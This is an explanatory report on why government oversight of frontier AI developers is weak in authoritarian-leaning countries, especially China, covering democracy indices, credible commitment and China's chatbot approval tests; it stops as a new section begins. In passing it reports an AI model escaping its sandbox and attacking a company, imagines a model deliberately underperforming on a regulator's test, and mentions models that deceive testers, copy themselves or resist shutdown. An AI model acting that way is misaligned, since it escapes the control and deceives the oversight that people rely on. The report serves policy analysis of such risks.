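# Government oversight of frontier AI developers in authoritarian-leaning countries: why it is hard to secure and what could take its place

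## What government oversight of an AI developer requires, and where it is in doubt

Government oversight of an AI developer requires a state that can obtain information from the developer, test its models, and order changes or a halt, and that answers to others for how it uses these powers. Most plans for managing the dangers of advanced AI assume that some government will do this. That assumption is least reliable in countries that are, to varying degrees, authoritarian-leaning, meaning that courts, the legislature, the press and elections place weak or weakening checks on the executive. Some of the most capable models come from such countries, mainly China. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are putting state money into their own AI industries, and observers disagree about whether the United States, home to most of the leading developers, now counts as authoritarian-leaning.

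A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks, whereas older systems did one job each. The definition includes models near the highest capability because a model slightly behind the best can still pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over a system. Governments also regulate AI for privacy, fraud and political content, and they can do all of this without addressing catastrophic risk.

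### Four parts, and one imagined finding

To oversee an AI developer, a government must get information, judge it, compel the developer to act, and answer for how it uses that power. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and its staff find in testing that the model can break into the control systems of electricity grids with almost no human help.

In a country with independent courts and a suitable statute, the company has to report the result. If the managers withhold it, an engineer can go to the regulator, or failing that to a journalist, with some legal protection. The regulator's specialists then repeat the test. They may disagree with the company about how far the result depended on an artificial set-up, and outside experts can publish on either side. Next the regulator orders the company to hold the release until it has fixed the problem. The company can challenge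 the order in court, where a judge will ask whether the regulator had the power to make it and whether the evidence supports it. Meanwhile the intelligence service has heard about the model and wants to use it. The service may get the model, but a legislative committee can summon the minister, an auditor can read the file, a newspaper can print the story, and an elected government can lose votes if it answers badly.

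None of this is certain to work. The legislature may never have passed the reporting law, the regulator may employ nobody able to run the test, and the company's lawyers may delay the order for a year while the model is on sale. Independent courts make it possible to correct mistakes in oversight, but they do not guarantee that oversight is good.

In a country whose judges take instructions from the ruling party or the palace, the early stages of responding to the same finding may well go faster. Officials can enter the company and demand everything without a warrant or delays from lawyers, and a halt can take effect the same day. Problems arise if the officials get it wrong or do not want to get it right. An engineer whose manager buries the result has nowhere safe to report it. The ministry's own specialists know which conclusion their superiors would like, and a university scientist who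 thinks they are mistaken cannot safely publish. The official who ordered the halt can lift it with a phone call. If the military wants a tool for breaking into foreign power grids, the finding becomes a reason to keep the model, and no committee, auditor or editor is in a position to ask where it went.

*Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by people who co-wrote the advocacy group Freedom House's yearly internet-freedom report, concedes that democracies can also build censorship into state-backed AI models. But it says the problem is sharper where civil society has hardly any means of holding the government to account.

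A defender of the second system could reply that a government does not have to be answerable to prevent mass harm. No ruling party wants its own grid attacked or a new pathogen spreading in its own cities, so self-interest will do what courts and newspapers do elsewhere. This argument is fairly strong for accidents that would strike at home. It is much weaker for a capability that the state would like to own, because then the officials' interest conflicts with everyone else's safety. Self-interest also gives foreigners no way to check that the halt happened and is still in force, so they have to take the government's word for it.

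### Control over a firm and limits on the state

Under the rule of law, known rules bind the government itself and independent courts enforce them. Rule by law means that a government uses law to direct others while nothing binds the government. The two can look much alike from inside a company, with the same statutes, inspectors and fines. The difference becomes visible when the law ought to stop the state itself.

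In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse points out that China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles European data protection law on paper and does govern dealings between citizens and corporations, but the state keeps its own access to the same data without meaningful independent oversight. Risse also cites Hong Kong, whose common law, independent judiciary and free press gave it the most distinct legal culture in China. When those protections conflicted with party control, Beijing overrode them with the National Security Law of 2020.

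A state can be able to control a firm yet unwilling to let others check the state itself. The Chinese state clearly has the capacity to control firms, and could stop a training run. A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, describes how it used that capacity between 2020 and 2022. Authorities suspended the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State entities took board seats in some technology companies. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

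An authoritarian-leaning government may also respond to criticism. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars objected in print, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version that July was softer (a later section covers what the rules now require before a release). This was real influence, but officials who grant a concession in response to lobbying can withdraw it when their priorities change, and the companies would have no court to enforce it.

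Risse distinguishes "governance reach", the practical ability to make and enforce rules, from "rights commitment", a dedication to human rights that actually constrains both the state and the market. In his account, China has the first without the second, and regulation there strengthens repression. Risse is writing about human rights in general, which is a broader subject than oversight of AI developers. A government could conceivably allow independent inspection of dangerous models and still read its citizens' messages, but inspectors would need much the same protections as any other critic, and it is hard to see how a government could limit those protections to AI safety.

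### What the indices measure

Two organisations measure these conditions. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral component with a liberal one (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*). The electoral component covers free and fair elections and freedom of expression, the media and association. The liberal component, which covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and legislative and judicial checks on the executive, comes closest to measuring the fourth part of oversight.

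The World Justice Project, an advocacy group in the United States, relies more on ordinary people. The Straits Times' *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026) reports that the newest edition of its index draws on more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 surveys of practitioners and experts. World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) bases its overall score, again from 0 to 1, on eight factors. One of them, constraints on government powers, covers whether the legislature, judges and independent auditors can check the government in practice, whether officials are punished for misconduct, whether the press and civil society can criticise without fear of retaliation, and whether power changes hands according to law. Another, regulatory enforcement, covers whether rules take effect and whether officials apply them without improper influence.

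The table below gives the latest standing of the four countries. V-Dem reports that the United States fell 0.18 on its index between 2024 and 2025. The San Francisco Bay Times gives the same fall as 24 per cent, so the score must have dropped from about 0.75 to about 0.57. The American figures for the 2026 Rule of Law Index come from La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho durante el gobierno* (2026), and China's 2026 rank comes from The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026).

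| Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | Rule of Law Index |
|---|---|---|
| China | Among the lowest in the world | 92nd of 143 in 2026; 0.48 in 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Among the lowest in the world | No score in the 2025 edition |
| United Arab Emirates | Not among the countries named as lowest | 0.64, 37th of 143 in 2025 |
| United States | About 0.57, 51st of 179 | 0.67, 30th of 143 in 2026 |

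The Emirates rank surprisingly high in the right-hand column, only ten places behind the United States in 2025 and ahead of Croatia and Greece, both members of the European Union. The breakdown that the World Justice Project (2024) published a year earlier largely explains this. Out of 142 countries, the Emirates came 11th for order and security and 26th for regulatory enforcement, but 109th for fundamental rights and 126th for open government, which covers public information, civic participation and complaints. The overall score combines the state's capacity to run things with its openness to being checked, so a high mark on one hides a low mark on the other. More surprisingly still, Hong Kong ranked 24th in 2025, three places above the United States, although by Risse's account the authorities there were arresting opposition lawmakers and journalists in the same years. The overall rank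 is therefore close to useless for judging whether a government would submit to a check on its handling of a dangerous model, and the separate factors are a better guide.

The more common criticism of such indices is that they record opinion. Experts who share a political outlook, or who have become pessimistic about democracy, may all lower a country's score without a corresponding change in its institutions. V-Dem publishes 95 per cent credibility intervals around its scores, which help account for disagreement among raters but cannot reveal a bias they share. Household surveys avoid relying on a small group of experts, but people who fear their government may speak well of it to an interviewer. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so scores from old and new reports are not comparable. These problems cast little doubt on where China or Saudi Arabia stands, but they matter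 a good deal for a country in the middle of the scale that is moving quickly.

### The dispute over the United States

Those who would count the United States among authoritarian-leaning countries point to how fast it has changed and which checks have weakened. Nord and colleagues find that the country has lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and that its level of democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1965. The measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell furthest, losing a third of its value in 2025 and reaching its lowest point in over a century. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, blames an administration that has undercut checks and balances, politicised the civil service and oversight bodies, and intimidated the judiciary. *Democracy indicators in US at lowest levels for 50 years, data shows* (Burke, 2026) reports a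 similar finding from an intergovernmental body. If a legislature cannot restrain the executive in general, there is little reason to expect it to do so over an AI model.

The opposing case begins with the United States' current rank of 30th out of 143 countries, which is still far above 92nd. La Opinión reports that the American score fell by 1.8 per cent for 2026 and that the country ranked 20th for open government. In the 2025 edition, the World Justice Project (2025) ranked it 36th for constraints on government powers. V-Dem describes the United States as "rapidly autocratizing" but does not call it an autocracy, a term it applies to the other four of the five most populous countries, India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan. It also reports that the electoral components of American democracy remain stable for now.

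That last point is weaker than it looks because, according to the V-Dem Institute (2026), experts assess the election indicators only in years with a national election. The American indicators therefore could not have changed in 2025. The next assessment will cover the midterm elections of November 2026.

The World Justice Project reports a decline of under 5 per cent across two yearly editions, while V-Dem reports one of 24 per cent in a single year. Part of the gap probably comes from what they count. Much of the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index covers crime, corruption and delays in civil courts, which change slowly. V-Dem gives more weight to relations between president, legislature and judges, where the change has been fastest. A reader can reasonably prefer the World Justice Project's figure if they care about the level, or V-Dem's if they care about the direction.

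Risse makes a different complaint about the United States, one that bears more directly on AI. He sees "technological power without governance" in a country that builds most of the leading models and has largely declined to regulate them. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. That is a failure to get information, which could occur even in a country with flawless courts. The fear that federal officials might coerce a developer is about answerability, and a later section examines it. Risse adds that his scheme allows each power to meet at most two of his three conditions, and that he has also written at length about American deficits in rights.

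### The developers and their distance from the frontier

The Chinese developers that matter most here include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. The two main developers in the Emirates are the Technology Innovation Institute and G42. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* describes the first as a state-funded research centre that built the Falcon models, and the second as a company with sovereign-wealth backing whose chairman is the government's national security adviser. Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025. Risse lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta on the American side.

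Judgements of how far the Chinese companies trail have shifted back and forth. According to the Carnegie history, many in the Communist Party believed around 2021 that China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, or even passed it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed them that they had fallen behind. Then, in early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier" in Carnegie's estimate. That estimate followed a single striking release, and developers now release new models every few weeks, so it is poor evidence of parity in late 2026. The comparison for the Emirates is even older, dating from 2023, when Falcon equalled or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures.

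For oversight, the exact length of a lag matters less than its effect, which is delay. A developer *L* months behind the leader will reach a dangerous capability roughly *L* months after the leader does, unless something slows it down. That leaves time to patch software or stock vaccines, but it does not make the follower's government any more answerable once the developer has the capability. An average lag can also mislead, because a company may trail on most tests but match the leaders on the one that matters most, such as finding flaws in other people's software.

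### Why a failure in one country matters in others

Malicious software and pathogens cross borders without anyone's permission, and so may the model itself. Falcon and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Once people abroad have downloaded a copy, no government can recall it, including the one that allowed the release. If one ministry decided in private to allow the release of the imagined grid-breaking model, it would become a problem for every country with a power grid.

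AI products have already spread one state's choices far beyond its borders. Risse cites a 2019 Carnegie count that found Chinese AI surveillance technology in at least 75 countries. This technology is not a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, but its buyers adopted the assumptions of the system it came from, with little protection for the people being watched.

Foreigners harmed by a model also have little recourse. If a model causes a blackout in another country, the people affected cannot vote against the minister who allowed its release, and they may struggle to bring a case even if the developer's country has good courts. Where the rule of law holds, though, they can at least benefit from domestic scrutiny, since newspaper reports and committee hearings make public some of what went wrong. Without these, a foreign government knows only what the developer's government chooses to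 tell it and what its own spies and testers can find out.

Rivalry between countries can also weaken oversight, and China offers direct evidence. Carnegie attributes China's softer line in 2023 to a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT, after which the leadership was willing to give up some control to close the gap. Within eight months, an American company's product had helped loosen Chinese regulation. Lax oversight in China or the Gulf can likewise give politicians in Washington or Brussels a reason to ask less of their own developers.

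## Why a government without legal limits cannot bind itself to its own rules

A government can sincerely announce a strict safety rule and still fail to convince anyone that it will keep the rule once doing so goes against its interests. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment, and it arises whenever someone makes a promise they will later be free to break. The problem is worst for rulers, because the courts and officials who would normally punish a broken promise work for them. North and Weingast (1989) analyzed it in *Constitutions and Commitment* by studying how seventeenth-century English kings borrowed money, and most of their reasoning applies to a government that writes safety rules for AI.

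### The English Crown and its lenders

In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10 per cent interest, for one year. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew. They then received no interest for several years, the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624, and they got their money back only in 1628. The terms had been clear from the start, but the king could dismiss judges who displeased him and make law by proclamation, so the terms held only as long as he wanted them to. Hardly anyone would lend to him willingly, and the Crown had to extract "forced loans" under threat.

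According to North and Weingast, a ruler can make his promises believable either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking them. They find that rulers have very seldom managed the first. A king who wants another loan next year has some reason to repay this one. But concern for his reputation stops restraining him when his survival is at stake, usually in a war, because future loans then matter little compared with the money in hand. It also stops restraining him when he finds another lender. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

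After the revolution of 1688 England took the second route. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Two kings had lost the throne in forty years, so the threat of removal was real. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The war with France explains why the Crown wanted to borrow so much, but not why lenders agreed, since earlier wars had driven kings to default. These figures can't show how much of the rise was due to the new constitution rather than other changes in those nine years, and North and Weingast acknowledge that the later Stuarts had also borrowed substantial sums before they partly defaulted in 1672. Even so, a rise of that size is hard to explain unless lenders had come to trust the government more.

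The limits on the king made him more powerful in one respect, because he could now strike bargains that nobody would have made with his predecessors. A government that could not secretly waive its own AI safety rules would have the same advantage when it asked other countries to restrain their developers. However, the king had a reason to accept limits because English lenders could refuse him money, whereas people abroad who are exposed to a dangerous model have no comparable leverage unless their own governments create it.

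### The commitment condition

The problem can be put as an inequality. A government gains by waiving its own safety rule when

B > c + p × e

Here *B* is the benefit the government expects from the waiver, minus any harm it expects to suffer from the model itself. The domestic penalty, *c*, is what it would face through courts, elections and the press. The probability that outsiders detect the waiver is *p*, and *e* is the penalty they impose if they do.

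A safety rule might forbid anyone to use the imagined model that can break into electricity grids, even though the armed forces want it. Suppose that waiving the rule is worth 10 to the government, in arbitrary units. In a country with strong courts, the waiver would bring injunctions, hearings and lost votes, which together amount to a loss of 12. If outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of finding out and would then impose a loss of 10, the total expected loss is 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 15, and the government does better to keep the rule. In a country with weak courts, the loss from injunctions, hearings and votes might be only 2. The total then falls to 5, so the government waives the rule.

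| Illustrative case | B | c | p | e | c + p × e | Does waiving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong courts | 10 | 12 | 0.3 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Weak courts | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Weak courts, better detection | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 11 | No |
| Weak courts, heavier foreign penalty | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 11 | No |
| Weak courts, smaller benefit | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Strong courts, national emergency | 20 | 12 | 0.3 | 10 | 15 | Yes |

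Foreigners cannot give a country independent courts, so they have little influence over *c*. Any substitute they offer for domestic oversight has to raise *p*, raise *e* or lower *B*. Outside testing of models and audits of developers raise *p*. Conditions on access to markets and chips raise *e*. An international agreement can lower *B*, because part of the benefit of a waiver is getting ahead of a rival, and that benefit shrinks if the rival is also holding back.

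Because detection and punishment multiply each other, a perfect test achieves nothing if nobody will act on the result, nor does a ruinous sanction if nobody can tell when to apply it. In the weak-court case, tripling either one is enough to make the government keep its rule. Doubling *p* to 0.6 and raising *e* by half to 15 has the same effect, and two moderate measures are probably easier to arrange than one extreme one.

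The emergency in the last row corresponds to the war in North and Weingast's argument. *B* is larger for a government fighting for survival. Such a government also cares less about penalties that are a year or two away, so *p* × *e* shrinks just when it most needs to be large. A court order takes effect at once, so it doesn't lose force in this way. The story of Edward I also applies to *e*, because a threat to cut off a country's chips loses its force once the country can make its own.

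The inequality is a simplification used here only to compare remedies. North and Weingast do not use it, and nobody can measure its four quantities for a real decision. It treats a government as one person weighing consequences, which leaves out the local official who hides a result from the capital and the ministry that lets a dangerous model through because it did not understand it. It also assumes that outsiders will carry out their threats. A government that threatens to cut off trade may later decide not to, because doing so would hurt its own exporters, so foreign penalties have their own commitment problem. The terms also affect one another, because a government that faces a heavy penalty will hide its waivers more carefully.

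The value of *c* also varies within a country, depending partly on the kind of rule. The American requirement that developers share safety test results came from an executive order, so a new president could lawfully cancel it in a day, even with good courts. In China, conversely, *c* is low but not zero. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that during the trade war of 2018 to 2020 American negotiators wanted China's concessions written into national law. A national law is harder for the leadership to go back on because many central and local agencies and courts apply it. China's 2023 generative AI rules lack that protection because seven agencies issued them as "interim measures".

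### Regulators who answer upward

An independent regulator would raise *c*, because its officials could refuse to go along with a waiver or could make it public. Officials in a one-party state have good reasons not to do either. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2021) describes Chinese agencies as parts of a single hierarchy in which superiors evaluate officials, so regulators are careful to stay within limits the leadership has set. Companies can in theory challenge an agency in court, but few do; Alibaba, for example, thanked the competition authority after receiving a record fine.

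The courts are part of the same hierarchy. Zhang quotes a saying among Chinese lawyers that law decides small cases and politics decides major ones, and cites research finding that judges are usually fair in commercial cases but not in political ones. Two AI start-ups in a contract dispute may therefore get a fair hearing, but a scientist who sued to stop the army using an unsafe model would be bringing a political case and probably would not get one.

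The Chinese state also has its own interests in the industry. It makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Zhang concludes that a government this involved lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation. She adds that American export controls on chips have further weakened its incentive to regulate strictly by intensifying the rivalry between the two countries. The state's involvement and the rivalry both raise *B* in the condition.

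Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, dispute the idea of an all-controlling state. They draw on company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents covering firms such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, and find that the state typically holds a minority stake in AI companies and leaves daily operations to private managers, often the founders. Local governments encourage companies with subsidies and tax breaks more than they coerce them, and the companies help to shape the rules. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not reveal every channel of influence. Their evidence is a good reason not to treat a Chinese developer as a government department. It is less reassuring about regulators, since a city that subsidises a developer and competes with other cities to host it has little reason to halt its work. A state that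 prefers persuasion may also be no more constrained than one that gives orders, if it can start giving orders whenever it likes.

### The halted Ant Group offering

It did switch in the autumn of 2020, when Ant Group, the payments and lending company associated with Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, was about to hold the world's largest share offering to date. Ant arranged loans to hundreds of millions of people and small businesses, but banks put up almost 98 per cent of the money and carried the risk of default. China's central bank had worried about this for years and was drafting stricter rules in 2018. The securities regulator, however, wanted a spectacular listing for Shanghai's new technology market and, in Zhang's account, fast-tracked Ant's application.

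On 24 October Ma said in a speech in Shanghai that state banks had a pawnshop mentality. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank responded with three days of commentaries. On 31 October a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat all similar financial businesses alike, which cleared the way for action against Ant. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma to a meeting and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of their joint loans. The Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant's share offering the next day, citing changes in the regulatory environment. Trading had been due to start within 48 hours. Ma then disappeared from public view for several months, according to HKU Bulletin (2022), a University of Hong Kong magazine.

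On Zhang's evidence, the securities regulator had been hurrying the offering along until the politics changed, though people sometimes cite the case as one in which that regulator blocked it. Zhang thinks the central bank's worry about risky lending was genuine and long-standing, so there was more to the case than a billionaire offending the leadership, which is how Western newspapers mostly told it. Both explanations can be true. The intervention may well have been right in substance, but what matters for oversight is that the central bank had a sound case and still waited more than two years while the leadership favoured growth, then got its way in ten days. If the leadership had wanted the listing more than it feared the risk, the offering would probably have gone ahead, even with the same officials holding the same evidence.

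### Swings between lax and harsh enforcement

Zhang sees the Ant case as part of a recurring cycle involving four groups: the top leaders, the regulators, the companies and the public. The leaders hold nearly all the power, but they are generalists with little time, so they delegate. While the leaders favour growth, regulators avoid strict action, companies lobby to keep it that way, and censorship limits public complaints. The leaders therefore learn of problems late. When a problem threatens social or financial stability, they order a campaign, and every agency rushes to show that it is tough. No court restrains the agencies, so they tend to go too far. Zhang compares the result to an engineering controller that can only switch abruptly between two states.

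Online lending between individuals went through the whole cycle. The number of Chinese platforms grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, while existing rules did not cover them and no regulator was clearly responsible for them. One of the largest, Ezubao, then turned out to be a fraud that had cost more than 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan. Protests broke out in 34 cities. Comprehensive rules followed in 2016, and by late 2020 the banking regulators had shut down nearly all of the industry.

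American policy swings too, but the courts slow the changes. Zhang gives the example of a federal judge who dismissed government competition cases against Facebook in June 2021, despite strong public pressure to act against large technology companies. Such a ruling is a defeat for the regulator and sometimes a mistake, but it also lets a company or a foreign government form a reasonable expectation of what the rules will be next year.

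Chinese regulators have mostly been lax on AI. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist, Zhang again describes Chinese regulation as repeated cycles of easing and tightening, and the interviewer notes her view that officials are going easy on AI to give Chinese companies an advantage. Regulation has tightened a little since then. In April 2026 five agencies issued rules for AI companions, which treat a user's emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. These rules place new restrictions on developers but aren't aimed at catastrophic risk.

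A late, harsh response is tolerable for bad loans, because the state can close the lenders and compensate some of the victims. Zhang expects the Chinese government to act decisively on AI once a danger is plain, because failure would damage its legitimacy. But she warns that by then it may be too late to reverse the harm. For an open-weight model that anyone can copy, this is close to certain. Foreign governments also can't learn much from a harsh phase about whether the rules will hold, because the last one ended when the economy slowed.

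### A treaty plan that needs independent regulators

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, shows how much can depend on regulators' independence. Its first phase would pause development of the most powerful models for 20 years under an international treaty. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would license developers and could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies and auction their assets.

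In 2025 a critic examined how the plan could fail in China and found that it depends on four things that Chinese politics does not reliably supply. The first is independent regulators, whom powerful officials and the companies they support find inconvenient and can pressure. The critic expects gradual concessions rather than an open breach. A regulator at first follows the treaty, then accepts an under-reported training run, then a test on which a model has deliberately underperformed. Eventually a developer is approaching the forbidden capability, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping. The second is honest local enforcement, but local governments have falsified pollution data to protect their industries. The third is companies with internal review boards that can resist management. The fourth is a national leadership that will stay in the treaty once it can make its own advanced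 chips and has less to lose by leaving.

The Ant Group case, which the critic cites as an example of regulatory capture, is better evidence that regulators follow the country's leaders. Capture normally means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, but here the company lost. Regulators' obedience to the leaders may be the more serious weakness for a treaty, because an inspector can report a captured regulator to the leaders but has nobody to appeal to when the leaders themselves want a rule waived.

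The fourth objection applies well beyond China. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority, and its courts did not stop it. Courts make it riskier for a government to break a rule secretly or unlawfully. They do much less to restrain a government that openly leaves an agreement through its exit procedure, although other countries then at least know that the agreement no longer binds that government.

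### Fast halts and competent nuclear regulators

There is a reasonable case that independence matters less than this suggests, partly because regulators without it can act quickly. Chinese regulators began investigating Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it within four months, whereas large cases of this kind can take years. A government that could stop a developer overnight would be useful if the developer were training something dangerous. The critic of *A Narrow Path* adds that Communist Party committees already sit inside Chinese technology companies and research institutes, and could bring a safety mandate from the leadership directly into laboratories. At OpenAI, by comparison, safety-minded board members and engineers were pushed out.

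The Alibaba investigation took only four months, but it came after about five years of inaction, since JD.com, a rival, had complained about Alibaba's practices in 2015. Much the same happened with the lending platforms. A centralised state acts fast once its leaders have decided to act, but they decide late. The delay could be worse with AI, because experts still disagree about which test results show a real danger, and officials who wait for certainty before alerting their superiors may wait a long time.

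China's civil nuclear industry is better evidence that regulation can work without an independent regulator. By most accounts the industry is regulated successfully, although the National Nuclear Safety Administration sits inside a ministry that the Party leads. The agency relies on technical competence, some openness and outside scrutiny, including visits by international inspectors. The critic suggests that AI regulators in China should aim for the same, since true independence isn't possible there.

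The commitment condition helps explain why this works for reactors. No part of the Chinese state wants an unsafe reactor, because an accident would happen on Chinese soil and set back a programme the leadership values. Once that harm is subtracted, *B* is small or negative, so a low *c* matters little. Engineers also know a great deal about how reactors fail, and the plants are few and impossible to hide. Building one takes years, which gives a competent inspector time to be heard.

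The state has the same self-interest in preventing AI accidents at home, and a skilled regulator inside a Party-led ministry could do useful work on them even though the science is far less settled. That self-interest does not extend to restricting capabilities the state wants for itself. For those, *B* is large, and a more competent regulator may even increase it, because the armed forces can use the test that identifies the most dangerous model to decide which one to ask for.

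## What China's regulators check before an AI model is released

China requires a company to get approval before it offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public, which few other countries do. Approval depends mainly on what the chatbot says. None of the required tests measures whether a model could break into an electricity grid or help someone make a pathogen, so regulators can approve a model without learning whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

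### One chatbot's route to approval

China's 2023 generative AI measures apply to chatbots offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators place almost every general-purpose chatbot in that group.

Algorithm registration is the easier step. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, the company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and submits a description of what the algorithm does and its own assessment of the risks. Officials then know who is responsible for the algorithm, but they can complete the registration without running the model.

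The generative AI filing takes longer. The company tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials read the file and try out the chatbot, then pass the case to the CAC in Beijing for a decision. The company cannot lawfully open the service until the CAC agrees, so the filing is in practice a licence.

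TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the tests. It issued the first version in March 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes that version as a supporting document for the assessment in Article 17. The current version is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it.

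| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of such content |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
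| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The company builds the question banks itself, subject to minimum sizes. The bank for testing answers must have at least 2,000 questions and be updated monthly. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. It cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive, because the questions the chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The company therefore has to train the chatbot to give acceptable answers about politics, which is harder than training it to refuse.

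After launch, the company must monitor conversations, suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material and redo its own safety assessment whenever it makes an important update. Article 19 of the 2023 measures lets inspectors demand technical help and an explanation of the training data and the algorithm, but much of what they see will be the company's own records. The standard's translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also question whether officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

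### What the questions leave out

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to spreading pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

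The list does not include biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks. An answer that gave a recipe for nerve gas might still count as a failure, because the list does include promoting terrorism, endangering national security and any other content that the law prohibits. Some companies probably ask their models about these weapons and attacks, but the standard does not require them to. A refusal also reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. To learn whether a model can break into a power grid, testers have to give it a simulated network and tools for attacking it, and see how far it gets.

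The pass marks also suit offensive speech better than dangerous knowledge. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on one political risk. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that answers all 25 unacceptably loses only 2.5 percentage points and can still pass easily if it does well elsewhere. The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 concern one risk, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, or 4 per cent. A chatbot can fail to refuse all 12 and still pass, because it is allowed to miss 5 per cent. An average is reasonable for insults, since a chatbot with millions of users will occasionally produce one. It would be a poor safeguard against help with weapons, even if TC260 added that to the list, because one complete answer could be enough.

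The standard does not cover loss of control either. Under it, companies should look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and separate the systems that train a model from those that run it. These are sensible security measures, but they do not show whether a model would deceive its testers, copy itself or resist a shutdown.

For some dangers, the process starts too late. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the grid-breaking model could spend months inside a company, or go straight to the armed forces, without the developer filing anything with regulators. A model can be dangerous during this period. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI model escaped this summer from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain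 it, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An approval process for public services would not have applied to that model while it was being tested.

The rules do not clearly cover open-weight releases, because the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, not someone who publishes a model's weights. If the developer also runs a chatbot on the same model, that chatbot needs approval, and the published weights will include any safety training the model received, though other people can then remove it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) that found flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. It also argued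 that open models help defenders. A good example is Hugging Face, which used the previous version to investigate the OpenAI attack after American models declined to help.

### Ministries, committees and their experts

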